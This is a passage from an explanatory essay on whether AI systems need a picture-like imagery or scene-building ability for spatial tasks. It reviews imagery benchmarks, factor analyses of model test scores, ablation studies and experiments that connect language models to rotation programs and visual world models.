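A comparison with video games can make the third explanation more precise. A game's physics engine stores the shape, position and motion of every object and computes what happens next. Its graphics engine computes how the scene looks from the player's position, but the physics can run with the screen switched off. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, argue that human thought has the same basic split between simulating a scene and rendering it, and that this is a natural division of labour in any cognitive system. They treat aphantasia as a case in which people simulate without rendering. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes a closely related theory, in which people first turn what they see into a spatial and physical representation and then run it forward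 step by step.

A simulation can answer the question about the armchair without a picture. Suppose the door is 80 centimetres wide and swings into the room through a quarter circle. The nearest corner of the armchair is 60 centimetres from the hinge along the wall and 50 centimetres out from the wall. The corner is then √(60² + 50²), or about 78 centimetres, from the hinge, so the door will hit it. The calculation doesn't require knowing the armchair's colour or how the room looks from the hallway.

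Luo and colleagues reject the split between simulation and rendering. Balaban and Ullman connect simulation with the brain's dorsal visual pathway, which handles spatial information for action, and rendering with the ventral pathway, which recognises objects. Luo and colleagues reply that the two pathways work together closely. For instance, researchers have decoded which object a person was seeing from activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which is part of the dorsal pathway. They argue that simulation and conscious imagery draw on the same finely detailed representation, which people with aphantasia have but cannot turn into an experience. They cite a study of 12 people who lost their imagery through brain damage. In every case the damage affected areas connected to the left fusiform gyrus, a region important for visual imagery, and the researchers found no significant damage in the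 prefrontal areas that Luo and colleagues think monitor such representations.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because two processes can share a representation even if one can run without the other. A game's graphics engine, for example, draws objects wherever the physics engine has put them. Luo and colleagues also allow that rendering may contribute nothing directly to spatial reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about how much detail a simulation needs. A few boxes with sizes and positions are enough for the door and the armchair, but they would leave out a coat that hangs over the arm of the chair and catches the door. Luo and colleagues think useful world models for AI will need that sort of detail, and they point out that robots have become better at handling objects since developers gave them richer visual features. They don't claim that only the human way could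 work.

### An imagery test for language models

McCarty and Morales gave language models a task that psychologists had thought people could do only with mental pictures. They adapted it from a 1989 experiment by Finke, Pinker and Farah. In one of the original items, the participant imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a capital J to the bottom centre, and then says what the result looks like.

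Most people who get it right say that the answer just appears to them, but they could also work it out in words. A capital D has a straight line on its left and a curve that bulges to the right. Turning it 90 degrees to the left moves its right side to the top, so the curve now bulges upwards over a flat line, like a dome. A J is a vertical line with a hook at the lower end. A dome with a hooked stick hanging from its centre is an umbrella.

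The test had 60 items, of which 48 were new, so that models could not have memorised the answers from their training data. One new item combines an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D into a computer mouse. One hundred adults each heard recordings of 15 items and were not allowed to draw. Many items had more than one reasonable answer. Three circles in a cluster above a letter v, for example, could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore had 376 other people rate, from 1 to 5, how well each answer described a drawing of the intended shape. They also rated every answer themselves, giving their own ratings the same weight as everyone else's.

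The September 2025 version gave the human average as 54.7% of the maximum score and put the best models about 9 to 12 percentage points higher. These percentages are average ratings, not shares of items solved. Since the lowest rating is 1 out of 5, a participant whose answers all missed completely would still get 20%. On the five-point scale used in a later version, people averaged 2.85, OpenAI's o3 3.13, o3-Pro 3.31 and GPT-5 3.35, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, averaged 3.65. McCarty and Morales set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they made many comparisons. The leads of o3-Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro over people pass that threshold, but o3's does not.

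Longer reasoning helped GPT-5, which averaged 2.04 at the minimal reasoning setting, 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high. This is consistent with the model working through the transformations in words, as in the umbrella example, though more computation might also help a model that used another method.

The human results from the same experiment also suggest that spatial tasks don't require mental pictures. Participants who reported more vivid imagery did no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse. The only participant with complete aphantasia had the fifth-highest score of the 100. One person's score is weak evidence, but four of the seven people with the most vivid imagery ranked 77th or lower.

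McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone may be enough for the task, though they leave open whether models use purely propositional reasoning, propositional reasoning informed by training on images, or something like pictures. The best-scoring models had all trained on both images and text, so their success doesn't show what a system could do with words alone. The models without image training did badly, but they were also weaker in general. In a closer comparison between two versions of Qwen 3, the one that could process images averaged 1.99 and the text-only one 1.58, a difference that could be due to chance. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that even models trained only on text can learn something about how things look.

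Despite similar averages, people and models made radically different mistakes on many items, McCarty and Morales (2026) report in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, a follow-up presented at a vision science conference. Different models tended to give the same answer, while people's answers varied more, and raters often preferred an individual person's answer to the models'. So the models probably don't solve the task the way most people do, which we would expect if there is more than one way to solve it.

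### Letting models draw

If the task required pictures, models should do better when they can make them. McCarty and Morales had several models generate an image at each step and use it to find the answer. o3's average score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as badly with images as without. The image generators of the time often failed to combine shapes as instructed, so these results may show only that inaccurate images don't help.

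Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*, separated the quality of the drawings from how models use them. They designed five kinds of puzzle that are hard to put into words. In one, the model has to choose the pieces that exactly fill an outline. In another, based on the game Rush Hour, it has to move cars out of the way so a red car can leave a crowded car park. The cars stand at odd angles rather than on a grid, so short descriptions don't capture their positions.

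Models that drew pictures while they reasoned were no more reliable than models that used only text, and often did worse. Their drawings became less accurate as the steps accumulated. Even when the researchers supplied correct drawings of every step, the models failed to use them on most of the puzzles. Other developers have trained models to produce internal visual tokens instead of finished pictures, but *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that these tokens contribute little to the final answer.

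Zeller and colleagues then gave models the Rush Hour puzzles as lists of numbers, with the position, size and direction of every car. People find this version extremely awkward, because they have to calculate whether two cars will collide instead of seeing it. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 had done far worse than people when given the puzzles as images, but with the numbers they did about as well as people who saw the images. The human group was only five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, but the models' improvement is striking. They could evidently plan the moves once they had an accurate layout, but they couldn't reliably get that layout from the picture.

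*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) made a larger comparison using SpatialGen-Bench, a new set of 470 questions about images. The questions cover 14 tasks, ranging from counting objects to planning a path. Some of the 31 systems answered in text. Others marked or redrew the image, and software converted the result into an answer that could be scored in the same way.

| Type of task | People | GPT-5.4 (text) | GPT Image 2 (images) |
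|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as counting and depth | 97.41 | 74.61 | 69.58 |
| Understanding, such as changing viewpoint | 85.71 | 44.29 | 47.14 |
| Reasoning, such as whether an object fits | 77.92 | 56.64 | 41.83 |
| Interaction, such as planning a path | 87.60 | 69.70 | 56.80 |
| Overall | 87.79 | 61.04 | 54.49 |

Each of these two systems had the best overall score for its kind of answer. Because they also differ in design, size and training, the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of drawing. A smaller model, SenseNova-Vision, was tested with both text and image answers, which allows a fairer comparison. It scored 46.78 overall in text and 32.70 in images, but on judgements of relative depth it scored 50 points higher when it could paint a map of what was near and far.

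GPT Image 2 also got 71 questions right that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two ways of answering complement each other. They may be right, but a second text model would probably also have got some of those questions right. The software could usually read the image answers that failed, and 88% of them clearly expressed a wrong answer. A system that misjudges how the room looks from the sofa will get the view wrong whether it draws it or describes it.

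The benchmark compares ways of answering rather than ways of thinking. A model that answers in text may have something picture-like in its internal activations, and one that draws may have reached its answer propositionally. The benchmark does show that a system can be given a way to draw without gaining the ability to work out what to draw.

### Adding a mode or adding the ability it serves

Answering questions about living rooms is an ability that many people get from mental imagery, which is one mode of thought. Developers can sometimes give an AI system the same ability in another way, for example with a program that rotates shapes. So a model without mental pictures doesn't necessarily lack something it needs for a task, even if people use pictures for it. This makes a model's missing modes of thought a poor guide to what it can't do.

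The format can still matter. In 1987, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon called two representations informationally equivalent if each contains everything needed to produce the other, and computationally equivalent only if it is also about as quick and easy to draw the same conclusions from both. A computer can store any picture as a list of numbers, so no task strictly requires a picture for the information it contains. But one format can take more work than another, depending on who is using it. A picture of the car park is far easier for people to use than a list of coordinates, while the list was easier for the language models that Zeller and colleagues tested.

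A picture-like format seems most likely to help where a description would have to be very long. To check whether two jagged pieces fit together, for example, a system can lay one over the other on a grid and look for gaps or overlaps, whereas a description would need the position of every notch. The same is true of Zeller and colleagues' sliding puzzle, in which the system has to restore a scrambled photograph and a small patch of colour or texture may show which pieces belong together. A picture may also help with subtle questions of appearance. If the friend on the telephone asks whether a green armchair would look wrong beside her curtains, the answer may depend on the exact shades and the light in the room, which the word "green" doesn't convey. Some answers are themselves spatial, such as a map of depth or the part of a handle that a robot should grip, and a system can mark these on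 an image more naturally than it can list them.

It is less obvious that changing viewpoint, the main difficulty in the sofa question, requires pictures. On SpatialGen-Bench's perspective task, people outscored the best system by 51 points, counting both systems that answer in text and systems that answer in images. If the main obstacle were that text conveys viewpoints poorly, the systems that answer in images should have closed much of that gap. They didn't, which suggests that both kinds of system have trouble forming an accurate layout or keeping it accurate as the viewpoint changes, and that a developer who added pictures would still have to solve that problem.

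## Evidence for separate abilities in test scores and inside AI models

If holding a layout in mind and changing viewpoint are separate abilities, some people and some AI models should be good at one and poor at the other. Psychologists have looked for such patterns for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers now analyse language models' scores in much the same way. They can also switch off chosen parts of a model and test it again, which nobody could do deliberately to a person's brain.

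### General and narrower factors

Psychologists often describe test scores with a general factor, which affects every test, and several narrower factors, each of which affects a group of similar tests. A person's score on a spatial test is then

score = a × g + b × s + e,

where g is the person's level on the general factor, s is their level on a spatial factor, and e covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The loadings a and b measure how heavily the test depends on each factor. Scores and factor levels are in standard deviations from the average, and g, s and e are unrelated to each other. It follows that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the general factor plus the product of their loadings on the spatial factor.

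A general factor is compatible with separate abilities. If a mental rotation test and a paper-folding test each load 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on the spatial factor, they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. A vocabulary test that loads 0.6 on the general factor but not on the spatial one correlates with each of them at only 0.36. Someone with an average general level and a spatial level two standard deviations above average should score about one standard deviation above average on both spatial tests and about average on vocabulary.

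Researchers often report how much of the variance in scores a single factor explains. This is roughly how well one number per person could account for everyone's results. If n tests all correlate with each other at r, the best single weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component, explains

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variance. Ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46%. In people the figure is typically 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The formula also shows that small sets of tests produce flattering figures, since even five completely unrelated tests give 20%.

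### A general factor without a general mechanism

The general factor may not be a single thing in the head, such as mental energy or the speed of the brain. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that overlapping processes could produce the same correlations. In a simple example, three mental processes are equally important and unrelated to each other. Test A uses the first and second, test B the second and third, and test C the first and third. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so they correlate at 0.5. One component then explains 67% of the variance, although no process contributes to all three tests.

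Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary understands more of a maths lesson and may pick up new words from it.

These explanations have different consequences for a developer. If there were a single mechanism, improving it would raise every score. On Thomson's account, a developer who had built the processes for test A would already have half of what tests B and C need. If abilities reinforce each other in AI systems too, a capacity added late might contribute less than one that developed alongside the others. We can't determine which explanation is true from the correlations at any one time.

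### More than one spatial ability

Even "spatial ability" may be too broad a name for what a developer wants to add. In *A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities* (2004), Mary Hegarty and David Waller compared tests of mental rotation with tests of perspective-taking, or imagining the view from another position. They found that the two abilities were distinguishable regardless of the testing method, but still quite highly correlated, so someone who is good at one will usually be good at the other.

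Answering the question about the window as seen from the sofa requires perspective-taking. Training a model to rotate objects might therefore help it answer this question less than the phrase "spatial ability" suggests.

SPACE, the spatial benchmark that Khoja and Hiscott used to show progress, also tests rotation and perspective-taking separately. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and found that the leading models of the time performed near chance on both. The models did much better on some tests of spatial attention and short-term memory, especially when the tests were in text. Those models are now old, and even at the time their scores couldn't show whether rotation and perspective-taking were separate in AI, because a system that lacks both abilities will perform near chance on both tests either way.

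### Factor analyses of AI models

Analyses of AI scores treat each model like a person who has taken all the tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) does this for creative work in six areas. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses ten standard benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had complete scores on the five he relied on most, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. He compares his results with a 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

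| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative areas | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure of almost 70%, although up to three components were larger than random data would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor. Even after allowing for a model's general level, it finds that models that do better on GPQA tend to do better on MMLU-Pro. Both tests rely heavily on knowledge, so this looks like a narrower factor for knowledge.

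All these figures are higher than the usual figure for people. But a general factor can only summarise the tests that went into it, and most standard benchmarks are in text. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten newer models pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with average scores on standard benchmarks (0.09), though this estimate is uncertain with so few models. In another test, models had to search boxes for tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only images and 0.99 when text accompanied them. A set of tests with more pictures and layouts might well produce a weaker general factor.

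Some sets of text tests do too. *DEPART* (2026) divides the variance in multilingual test scores by source. On language-understanding tests, a model's overall level accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tests, which covered maths, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, the largest source was particular models being good at particular tests, at 46.3%. This typically moved a score by about 12 percentage points, while a model's overall level moved it by about 6.

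### What else the models have in common

If a researcher gave a vocabulary test and a long-jump test to children aged three to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children know more words and jump farther. The correlation would not show that vocabulary and jumping depend on a common ability.

Language models differ in size much as those children differ in age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that the number of weights could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. By the formula above, one component's share of the variance would fall from about 66% to about 51%. Kearns concludes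 that the dominant factor in ordinary analyses appears to be a proxy for model size.

A good deal of correlation remains, though. Some of it may reflect a real general ability, but some may arise because the number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale. A model trained on far more text than another of the same size will probably be better at most tasks.

Release date has a similar effect, because later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on which of the five tests was used. Once he removed this trend, the average correlation between tests was 0.71, and one component explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Progress over time evidently doesn't fully explain the general factor, although 19 models is a small sample.

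Krakauer also thinks that models have begun to specialise. When he removed the general component, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a hidden trade-off between reasoning (hard maths and science) and execution (programming and simpler maths). But much of the pattern is probably a result of removing the general component. All five tests loaded almost equally on it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others. Five such scores would have an average correlation of about −1/4 even without a trade-off. The particular pairings may still be meaningful, but the correlation between hard maths and science fell from 0.92 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among the seven that followed.

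Shared training data is harder to remove. Most models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and companies train with popular benchmarks in mind. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Kearns also used. They point out that many of these models are also altered copies of a small number of base models, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

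Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the scores and preferred one with a general factor plus a factor for each benchmark. In this structure, a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises with its level on the general factor and on the factor for the question's benchmark, and falls with the question's difficulty. The general factor rose reliably with model size, while most of the benchmark factors hardly depended on size.

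The factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended mainly on how developers had tuned the model after pre-training. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on this factor but lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The loss was less consistent than the gain, and nobody assigned the tuning at random, so the same teams may have made other changes. Still, this result is better evidence about separability than the size of the general factor, because it suggests that developers have changed one ability a great deal without matching changes in the others.

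### Rotating and counting blocks

Few of these analyses include spatial tests. The benchmark *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, July 2026) showed people and eight models images of stacked objects, such as boxes and soup cans. The main task was to count all the objects, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the visible ones. Nine further tasks tested possible steps towards this count, such as counting the columns or the visible objects. Two rotation tasks showed the same stack from two sides, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and asked how many objects were visible from one side but not the other.

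Rim and colleagues then tested whether a responder who was right about a scene in one task tended to be right about it in another, after accounting for some scenes being harder for everyone. In people, the two rotation tasks correlated at 0.39, more strongly than either did with any counting task. The same pattern appeared in four of the eight models. In the other four (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Kimi), rotation was linked about as strongly, or more strongly, to inferring hidden objects.

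This is modest evidence for a separate rotation ability. The two rotation tasks have the same format and nearly the same wording, which could make their results agree even without a shared ability. The four models that resemble people in this respect are also not independent cases, since two are versions of Qwen and a third, VLA-0, is a robot-control model built on one of those two. In the other four models, the link with hidden objects makes sense, because working out what is visible from the far side of a stack requires some idea of what is behind the front.

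The scores themselves are more striking:

| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all objects | 82.1% | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 46.4% | 40.1% | seventh of the eight models |

Claude scored close to people on rotation but far below them on counting. Qwen was the best model at counting but one of the worst at rotation. So a model's rank on one spatial task may not predict its rank on another well, and people's results don't predict well which tasks will be hard for a model.

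### Disabling parts of a language model

Correlations can't show which parts of a network an ability depends on, so researchers disable some of the network's units and measure the damage. Units are the small elements whose activity the network passes from layer to layer, and researchers usually disable them by setting that activity to zero. They then compare the damage with the damage from disabling the same number of randomly chosen units.

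AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 language models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded most differently to the two. Disabling a small percentage of these units drastically worsened the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling random units did not.

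This is good evidence that the selected units matter for language, but weaker evidence that they matter only for language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do sums or play chess, and they can show this without words. A language model that can no longer process sentences can't read a question about a living room, so the test can't easily show which of its other abilities are intact.

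The same team looked for units that specialise in demanding reasoning or in understanding other people's beliefs, and found them in some models but not in others. If one network has such units and another with similar abilities lacks them, the abilities probably don't require them.

A study of mathematics removed one ability more selectively. In *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), Bryan Christ and colleagues identified weights that were important for maths problems and excluded those that were also important for general language tasks. Setting the remaining maths weights to zero removed the models' ability to solve maths problems without much effect on their general language ability. The method partly explains this selectivity, because it had already excluded the weights most likely to do wider damage. But the models might have had no maths-specific weights, and they had enough that removing them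 stopped the models from solving maths problems.

Jack Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire started with memorisation instead. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), they removed components of the weights that seemed to serve particular memorised passages more than general processing. The models then recited much less of their training text. They also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but could still reason logically and find facts in a given passage. Most people would group arithmetic with reasoning, so a developer who relied on the ordinary names of abilities might have wrongly expected the removal to affect both in the same way.

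A double dissociation would strengthen the case for separate abilities, though Plaut's simulations give reason for caution here too. These experiments cover only language, mathematics, memory and social understanding, so they don't show whether any model has units that specialise in constructing scenes.

### From separate abilities to separate engineering

Correlations between test scores describe only the models developers have built. If companies mostly improve models by making them larger and training them on more data, nearly all scores will rise together, whether or not someone could have raised one alone. So a strong general factor is weak evidence that abilities can't be added one at a time. A low correlation between two abilities is more encouraging because it means existing methods have already produced models with one and little of the other, though it doesn't show how to do this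 on purpose.

Even deliberately raising one score may not improve the ability behind it. Rim and colleagues trained a version of Qwen only on the total number of objects in each scene. Its counting accuracy rose from 2.9% to 40.1%, but it got every question about hidden objects wrong and repeated the total for 88% of the questions about individual steps. The researchers caution that the model had learned to answer only with totals, so these failures may partly reflect how they asked the questions.

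Disabling units shows what a finished model depends on, but not what a developer could add to it. Copying the language units from one model into another would probably achieve nothing, because they depend on signals from the rest of their own network. Christ and colleagues came closer to testing whether an ability can be added when they slightly strengthened the maths weights instead of removing them. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 4 to 17%, and behaviour on other tasks stayed the same. However, the models could already do some mathematics, so this result doesn't show that a developer could add an ability a model lacks.

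Developers can also train different parts of a model to do different work. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues split the layers of an existing language model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained each to specialise. Removing a module then harmed performance most on tasks in its own area. But the original model had already learned about all four areas, so this is better evidence that developers can separate existing abilities than that they can add a new one on its own. To show that, they would have to start with a model that can't construct scenes, add the ability, and find that the model uses it and keeps its other abilities.

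## Attaching a scene-building component to a language model

A developer can also give a language model a scene builder as separate software, without changing the model's weights. The scene builder could be a 3D drawing program, a physics simulator or another neural network that generates images. Developers can build and test it by itself, which makes the second premise much easier to satisfy. The third premise then becomes the difficult one, because the scene builder is useless unless the language model can work with it.

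To answer the question about the view from the sofa, a language model and a program that can build the room have to go through a loop of four steps:

| Step | In the living room | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model decides that it needs a scene and describes the room and the viewpoint in the program's format | It answers from a rule of thumb instead, or puts the window in the wrong wall |
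| Simulation | The program builds the room and works out the view from the sofa | It moves or leaves out an object |
| Returned result | The program sends back a picture, a list of positions or some other output | The output omits what matters, such as a window just outside the frame |
| Interpretation | The model reads the output and then answers or makes another request | It misreads the picture or stops too early |

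If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole loop succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Some questions need several rounds, which give the model more chances to make mistakes and to notice them.

### Turning blocks for GPT-5.2

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested the loop with a simulation step that could hardly fail. It used 40 mental rotation problems from the SpatialViz benchmark. Each problem shows a small stack of cubes and three other stacks. Two of the three are the original seen from another angle, and the model has to find the one that isn't.

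A program stored a 3D model of every stack. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, could send it commands such as "left:30", which turned a stack 30 degrees to the left, and the program returned a picture of the new view. GPT-5.2 could then turn the stack again, repeating this until it answered. Hayashi and Hirata had built the 3D models and matched their starting angles to the pictures by hand, so GPT-5.2 never had to describe a stack to the program. They also required at least five rounds, because otherwise GPT-5.2 tended to answer without turning the stack.

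| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 50% |
| With a program that turns the stacks step by step | 50 to 62.5% |
| With the same program and a hint to look from all the way round | 52.5% |
| With a command that resets stacks to standard views | 85 to 97.5% |
| People, in the original SpatialViz study | 79.16% |

The paper's text gives a range of 50 to 62.5% over ten runs for step-by-step turning, but the lower end appears to be 55% in its table of results. The gain is small either way. The best run solved 25 of the 40 problems, five more than the model alone. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score eight percentage points higher or lower on 40 problems by luck, so it isn't clear that the program helped.

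Newer or rival models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 45 to 52% over three runs. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote "cw" for a clockwise turn where the program needed "rotate:cw", and Gemini 3 Pro had not finished after 12 hours. Failures like these show how easily the request step can break down, but they are weak evidence of whether a model understands space.

### Where the loop broke down

The program turned the stacks correctly, so GPT-5.2 must have been choosing the wrong turns, misreading the pictures, or both. Hayashi and Hirata print part of one attempt that they consider representative. GPT-5.2 first counted five cubes in the original stack, then six, with one raised above the others. By the twelfth round it interpreted all six as lying flat. After calling C very likely the odd one out, it finally chose B. It also often turned stacks away from a match, even when they were already close.

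A simpler test suggests that the model could hardly detect rotation in the pictures. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of the same stack, the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked which way the stack had turned. The model identified only one of the six directions they tested, the turn to the right. It answered "right" in four of the six tests, so even that correct answer may have been luck.

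They then asked the language model to rotate one view of a stack until it matched another, with up to 12 rounds for each pair. It succeeded with 14 of 80 pairs. VGGT, a network trained to work out camera positions from images, calculated the correct rotation for 41 of the 80. VGGT is also a transformer, so Hayashi and Hirata conclude that the limitation probably comes from how developers train language models rather than from the transformer design.

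Hayashi and Hirata found that VGGT recovered left and right turns at every angle they tried, but failed when an object tipped far forwards or backwards, and for most sideways rolls of more than 30 degrees. They attribute these failures to its training on mostly upright scenes. A developer could attach VGGT as a second component that supplies the language model with the angle to turn each stack, but on these objects the angle would be wrong about half the time.

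The hint to look from all the way round should have made planning unnecessary, because GPT-5.2 could ask for a long series of views and pick one that matched. It still got only 52.5%, in a single run. The series might not have included exactly the right angle, but Hayashi and Hirata thought the main problem was comparing the pictures. The model often went back to describing the stacks in words instead of comparing the pictures directly.

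They conclude that current models lack the basic visual abilities needed to use imagery. This is well supported for GPT-5.2, but newer models score far higher on related tasks. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 85.3% of puzzles in which it had to move or turn objects on a screen and correct itself after each result, though most of the strongest models' remaining failures came from misreading the screenshot.

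### A better interface or an easier task

The reset command improved results much more than anything else did. Hayashi and Hirata had built the matching stacks in the same coordinates, so when GPT-5.2 reset two of them, the program returned identical pictures and the model only had to compare flat images. Hayashi and Hirata regard this as a way around the task, which it is if the task is meant to test mental rotation.

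A developer who only wants correct answers might see it as a better interface. The program did the part the model was bad at and gave the model a question it could answer. But in this experiment, that worked only because the people who built the stacks had already lined up the matching ones. With new objects, something would have to work out the alignment first.

For stacks of cubes, ordinary software could do this easily. A cube has only 24 orientations that line up with a given set of axes, so a program with the 3D models could try them all and report which stacks match. It would never make a mistake, but it would do the whole task, and the language model would only pass on the answer. Designers face the same trade-off with any such tool. A command that returns "the window is on the right" gives the model nothing to misread, but doesn't help it find out whether the door hits the armchair.

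Smaller changes to the returned result can also have large effects. In *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, Monjoree and Yan (2026) gave GPT-5.6 a rotation test of 30 questions with five options each. On its own, it got 13.3% right, which is worse than guessing. It got 40 to 48% when instructed to describe the object's features, predict where they would go and eliminate options. With the same kinds of instructions and labelled x, y and z axes drawn on the pictures, it got 96 to 100%. Students in a large study averaged 63.6%.

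With the axes but not the instructions, the model scored only 26.7%, so it needed both a clearer picture and a procedure for reading it. One step in the procedure was to check whether the axes in each option matched the model's prediction, so the model may have used the labels to solve the problems with little attention to the shapes. The researchers told the model not to search for the questions and answers, which are available online, but it may have seen them in training.

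### Components that imagine pictures

Nobody has a ready-made 3D model of the friend's living room, and a drawing program can't do much without one. Some researchers have therefore paired language models with visual world models, which are networks that receive a picture and a movement and generate a picture of what would be visible afterwards. This avoids the need for an exact 3D description, but the simulation step can then fail too.

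*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied when such pictures help. On SAT-Real, a set of spatial questions about images, a multimodal model scored 62.0% alone and 66.6% when a world model generated extra views for every question. If the system had used the views only when they led to a correct answer, it would have scored 75.3%. These figures imply that the views corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and made about 9 correct answers wrong. In one case, the generated view left out a white table that mattered to the question. Generating the views also made the system about 30 times slower.

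A good system would therefore generate views selectively. Yu and colleagues first had a language model decide whether each question needed a view and, if so, plan a few small movements, such as a nine-degree turn or a quarter-metre step. They compared this system with MindJourney, an earlier one that generated views for every question. InternVL3, a fairly small multimodal model, scored 59.3% alone and 66.7% with MindJourney, which called the world model about 12 times per question. With the more selective system, it scored 68.0% with fewer than one call per question.

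Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate small model to make the decision. The model received a reward when the final answer was correct, a small penalty for each movement it requested, and a larger penalty if it skipped the extra views and the answer was wrong. This training raised the score to 69.3%. On questions about another viewpoint, which are the closest to the sofa question, the trained system scored 54.5%, compared with 42.4% for the untrained selective system and 45.4% for InternVL3 alone.

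This is some of the best evidence for the third premise. The world model and the model that answered the questions both stayed unchanged during this training, so at least part of the skill of using a component can be added separately. The skill still had to be learned, though, and the gain was modest. *World2VLM* (2026) instead uses world models as teachers during training, so that the language model doesn't need to call them when it answers.

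*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that generating a picture of the outcome before answering could make a model's answers worse. The questions asked what would be true after an object moved, such as which other objects would be near it. In simulated homes, PSI-0.6, a single model that can both generate pictures and answer questions, scored 50.7% when it generated a picture first and 55.7% when it answered directly. A version trained to answer directly scored 73.1%.

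The errors depended on how much detail a question required. Accuracy fell by 18.2 percentage points on questions about how many objects would be nearby, which required every object to stay in its exact place. It did not change on questions about left and right, where a rough picture is enough. In one generated picture, the coloured dot marking a garbage can had disappeared, so the model could not identify the object the question was about.

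Liu and colleagues also tested how much a perfect picture would help by showing models the real outcome. With photographs of tabletops from robot experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 percentage points higher than when it had to imagine the outcome, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.0 points higher. Both already scored above 85%, so even a perfect picture generator would have added only a few points on these questions.

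In the simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra scored only 60.2% at best, so there was more room for improvement. But seeing the true outcome made all the companies' own models less accurate. Liu and colleagues think the models had trouble judging distances in the images. GPT-5.2 also received correct pictures but couldn't read them well enough. Because of cost, the companies' models answered only 20 to 50% of the questions. Every question involved one object moving without turning, so neither result establishes how the models would handle more complicated scenes.

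### Turning a description into a program

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum describes an arrangement in which a language model translates a description into a probabilistic program, and other software runs the program to get the answer. The language model never has to read a picture. Tenenbaum also argues that world modelling should come before language, but developers can use the arrangement without accepting that.

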